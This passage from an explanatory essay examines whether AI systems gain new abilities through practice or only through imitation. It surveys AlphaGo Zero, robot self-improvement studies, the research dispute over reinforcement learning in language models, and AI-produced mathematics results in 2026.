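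The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, and it played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

In this case, the system that was better at predicting experts' moves was the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later played others more often. It also learned in a different order from people, mastering ladders (long forced chases along a diagonal) late, although human beginners learn about them early. It became stronger than human players, and its learning process was apparently different.

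Go suits this kind of practice unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules determine the winner, and losing a game does no harm. The finished network also has fixed weights, like any clone. The ability to keep improving belonged to the whole training program, including the search, the games and the weight updates.

### Robots that practise

Unlike a game-playing program, a robot can't make millions of attempts overnight, and it isn't given an exact score. Vedder argues that robots still need practice, because imitation leaves them unreliable and people can't correct a robot by hand for every new task.

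Physical Intelligence built such a system in 2025 with its π*0.6 model. The robot first learned from demonstrations, then attempted the tasks itself, with people sometimes taking over to correct it. A second network learned to estimate how close each situation was to success, and the company used these estimates to label every action as better or worse than expected. It then trained the policy on all the labelled data and prompted it for better-than-expected actions. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and on the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

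Some of that improvement came from the human corrections, which are further demonstrations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, left them out. They began by training three models on videos of people:

- a policy that proposes hand movements,
- a dynamics model that predicts what a movement will do to the scene,
- a value model that estimates how close the scene is to success.

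The robot then made its own attempts. Whenever an attempt failed from a recoverable position, the program generated several possible corrections, predicted the result of each, and added the most promising one to the training data. The average success rate over seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention.

A comparison on five of the tasks shows how much the corrections mattered:

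| Training | Their own policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% | 62.7% |
| Physical Intelligence's method, without human corrections | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Corrections chosen by the program | 85.3% | 88.0% |

Besides movements to copy, the models in this experiment learned from the videos how objects respond and what progress looks like, which let the robot learn from its mistakes. The videos therefore contributed to the robot's ability to learn, even though the people in them weren't showing anyone how to learn. But Chen and colleagues still had to provide the cycle of attempts, corrections and retraining, and the robot improved at tasks that someone had already chosen and demonstrated.

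### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued generally for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific results lie outside what people have recorded. Data that a system generates by acting can become more useful as the system improves. They conclude that future systems should learn mainly from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or a person's heart rate.

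They also warn that a system that imitates human reasoning inherits its errors. A system that had learned to reason like people who lived thousands of years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits. To replace such beliefs, it would have to make predictions and see them fail.

The argument is strongest for tasks with a score that is easy to obtain and trustworthy. A measured reward may leave out much of what people want, just as the recorded path did not show whether the person cared about the potted plant. Silver and Sutton's examples also rely on recordings at the start. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Learning from the human proofs first allowed it to succeed often enough in practice to learn from its own attempts.

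### Whether practice creates abilities in language models

Language models follow the same sequence, and Vedder offers one explanation of what reinforcement learning adds. Next-token prediction can encourage a confident guess, because a guess often shares more words with the right answer than an admission of ignorance does. Reinforcement learning scores the final result, so a model does better if it checks its steps and notices its mistakes.

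This could mean that practice creates an ability to reason, or that it makes a model use an ability it already had from imitation. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

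1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose there are two problems. The original model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never:

| | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one or a few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more. The training had apparently made good answers more common, but made some that were already rare even rarer. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces solved problems that the original model could not.

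One of the two main replies, *ProRL* (2025) from the chip company Nvidia, reports that the result depends on how long the model practises and on what problems. Nvidia's researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest in areas such as mathematics, where the original model was already strong.

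The other reply is that a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. If the solution to a problem is a small whole number, a model that writes hundreds of answers will sometimes guess it. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead on several tests even with many attempts.

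Part of the dispute is about what it means to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some favourable conditions. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts, and can't tell which attempt succeeded, doesn't meet that standard under ordinary prompting. But it could still produce the steps of the proof, which is what Yue and colleagues care about.

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, asked instead how well each kind of training carries over to changed rules. In a card game, a model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to left and right. These are the success rates under the new rules:

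| | Card game | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11.5% | 80.8% |
| After more imitation | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 91.8% |

More imitation training, unlike reinforcement learning, made the model stick to the old rules. But reinforcement learning failed without some imitation first, because the model didn't follow the answer format well enough to earn a score.

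*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to the training data. Every example had used the same instructions, so the model could fit the data without using them. When the data included varied instructions and written-out reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning in the same card game and in a box-pushing puzzle. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too general. The model ignored instructions that never changed, much as the robots ignored theirs because the scene already identified the task.

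### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

A system that solves a problem nobody has solved can't be repeating a recorded answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully settle 63% of the problems and prove special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

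Other results came out in the same few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems by early December. The best-known was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic solved on November 20 using the company's internal models.

Shortly before the October release, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) repeated several cautions from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies had announced successes without saying how many problems their systems had failed to solve, and outsiders couldn't tell how much mathematicians had guided the work or how much of a solution was already in print. For the October results, the count of 4,000 attempts answers the first concern, and the use of single prompts largely answers the second. A system may still be combining published results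 in a new way, but doing so takes an ability to handle cases that no recording contains. These systems therefore have a generative capacity in mathematics. Lucky guesses can't explain the October results, because a computer has checked many of the proofs line by line and only 21% of the results are counterexamples.

Byrnes had expressed a more specific doubt in March. Byrnes thought language models were good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones and building on them, and mathematicians seemed to agree. Some of the new proofs fit that description. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues note that the paper excluding zeros of the Riemann zeta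 function from a wide region describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together, though it also proves a new sieve.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, is harder to reconcile with the doubt. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Moshkovitz had only just started to read it, and hardly anyone then understood any of the new papers. But if Moshkovitz is right, a model constructed an unfamiliar mathematical object and then reasoned about it correctly within a single paper.

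Byrnes's main argument is about building a whole new field over years, with each concept resting on earlier ones. Most of the October results took about three hours of computing each, so they hardly test this argument. A few of them do build on others. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. This is some evidence that models can use new results without first training on them, but it isn't strong, because one can apply a theorem without having absorbed the ideas behind it.

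It's also unclear from the proofs which stage of training produced the ability. The systems had learned from human text, practised with their attempts scored (reinforcement learning), and then had hours to search for each proof. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results. A laboratory could learn more by giving the same problems to the model from before reinforcement learning, with the same proof checker and amount of computation. If that earlier model found many of the proofs, most of the ability would have come from imitation, but if it found none in thousands of attempts, practice would have added something that the recordings hadn't taught.
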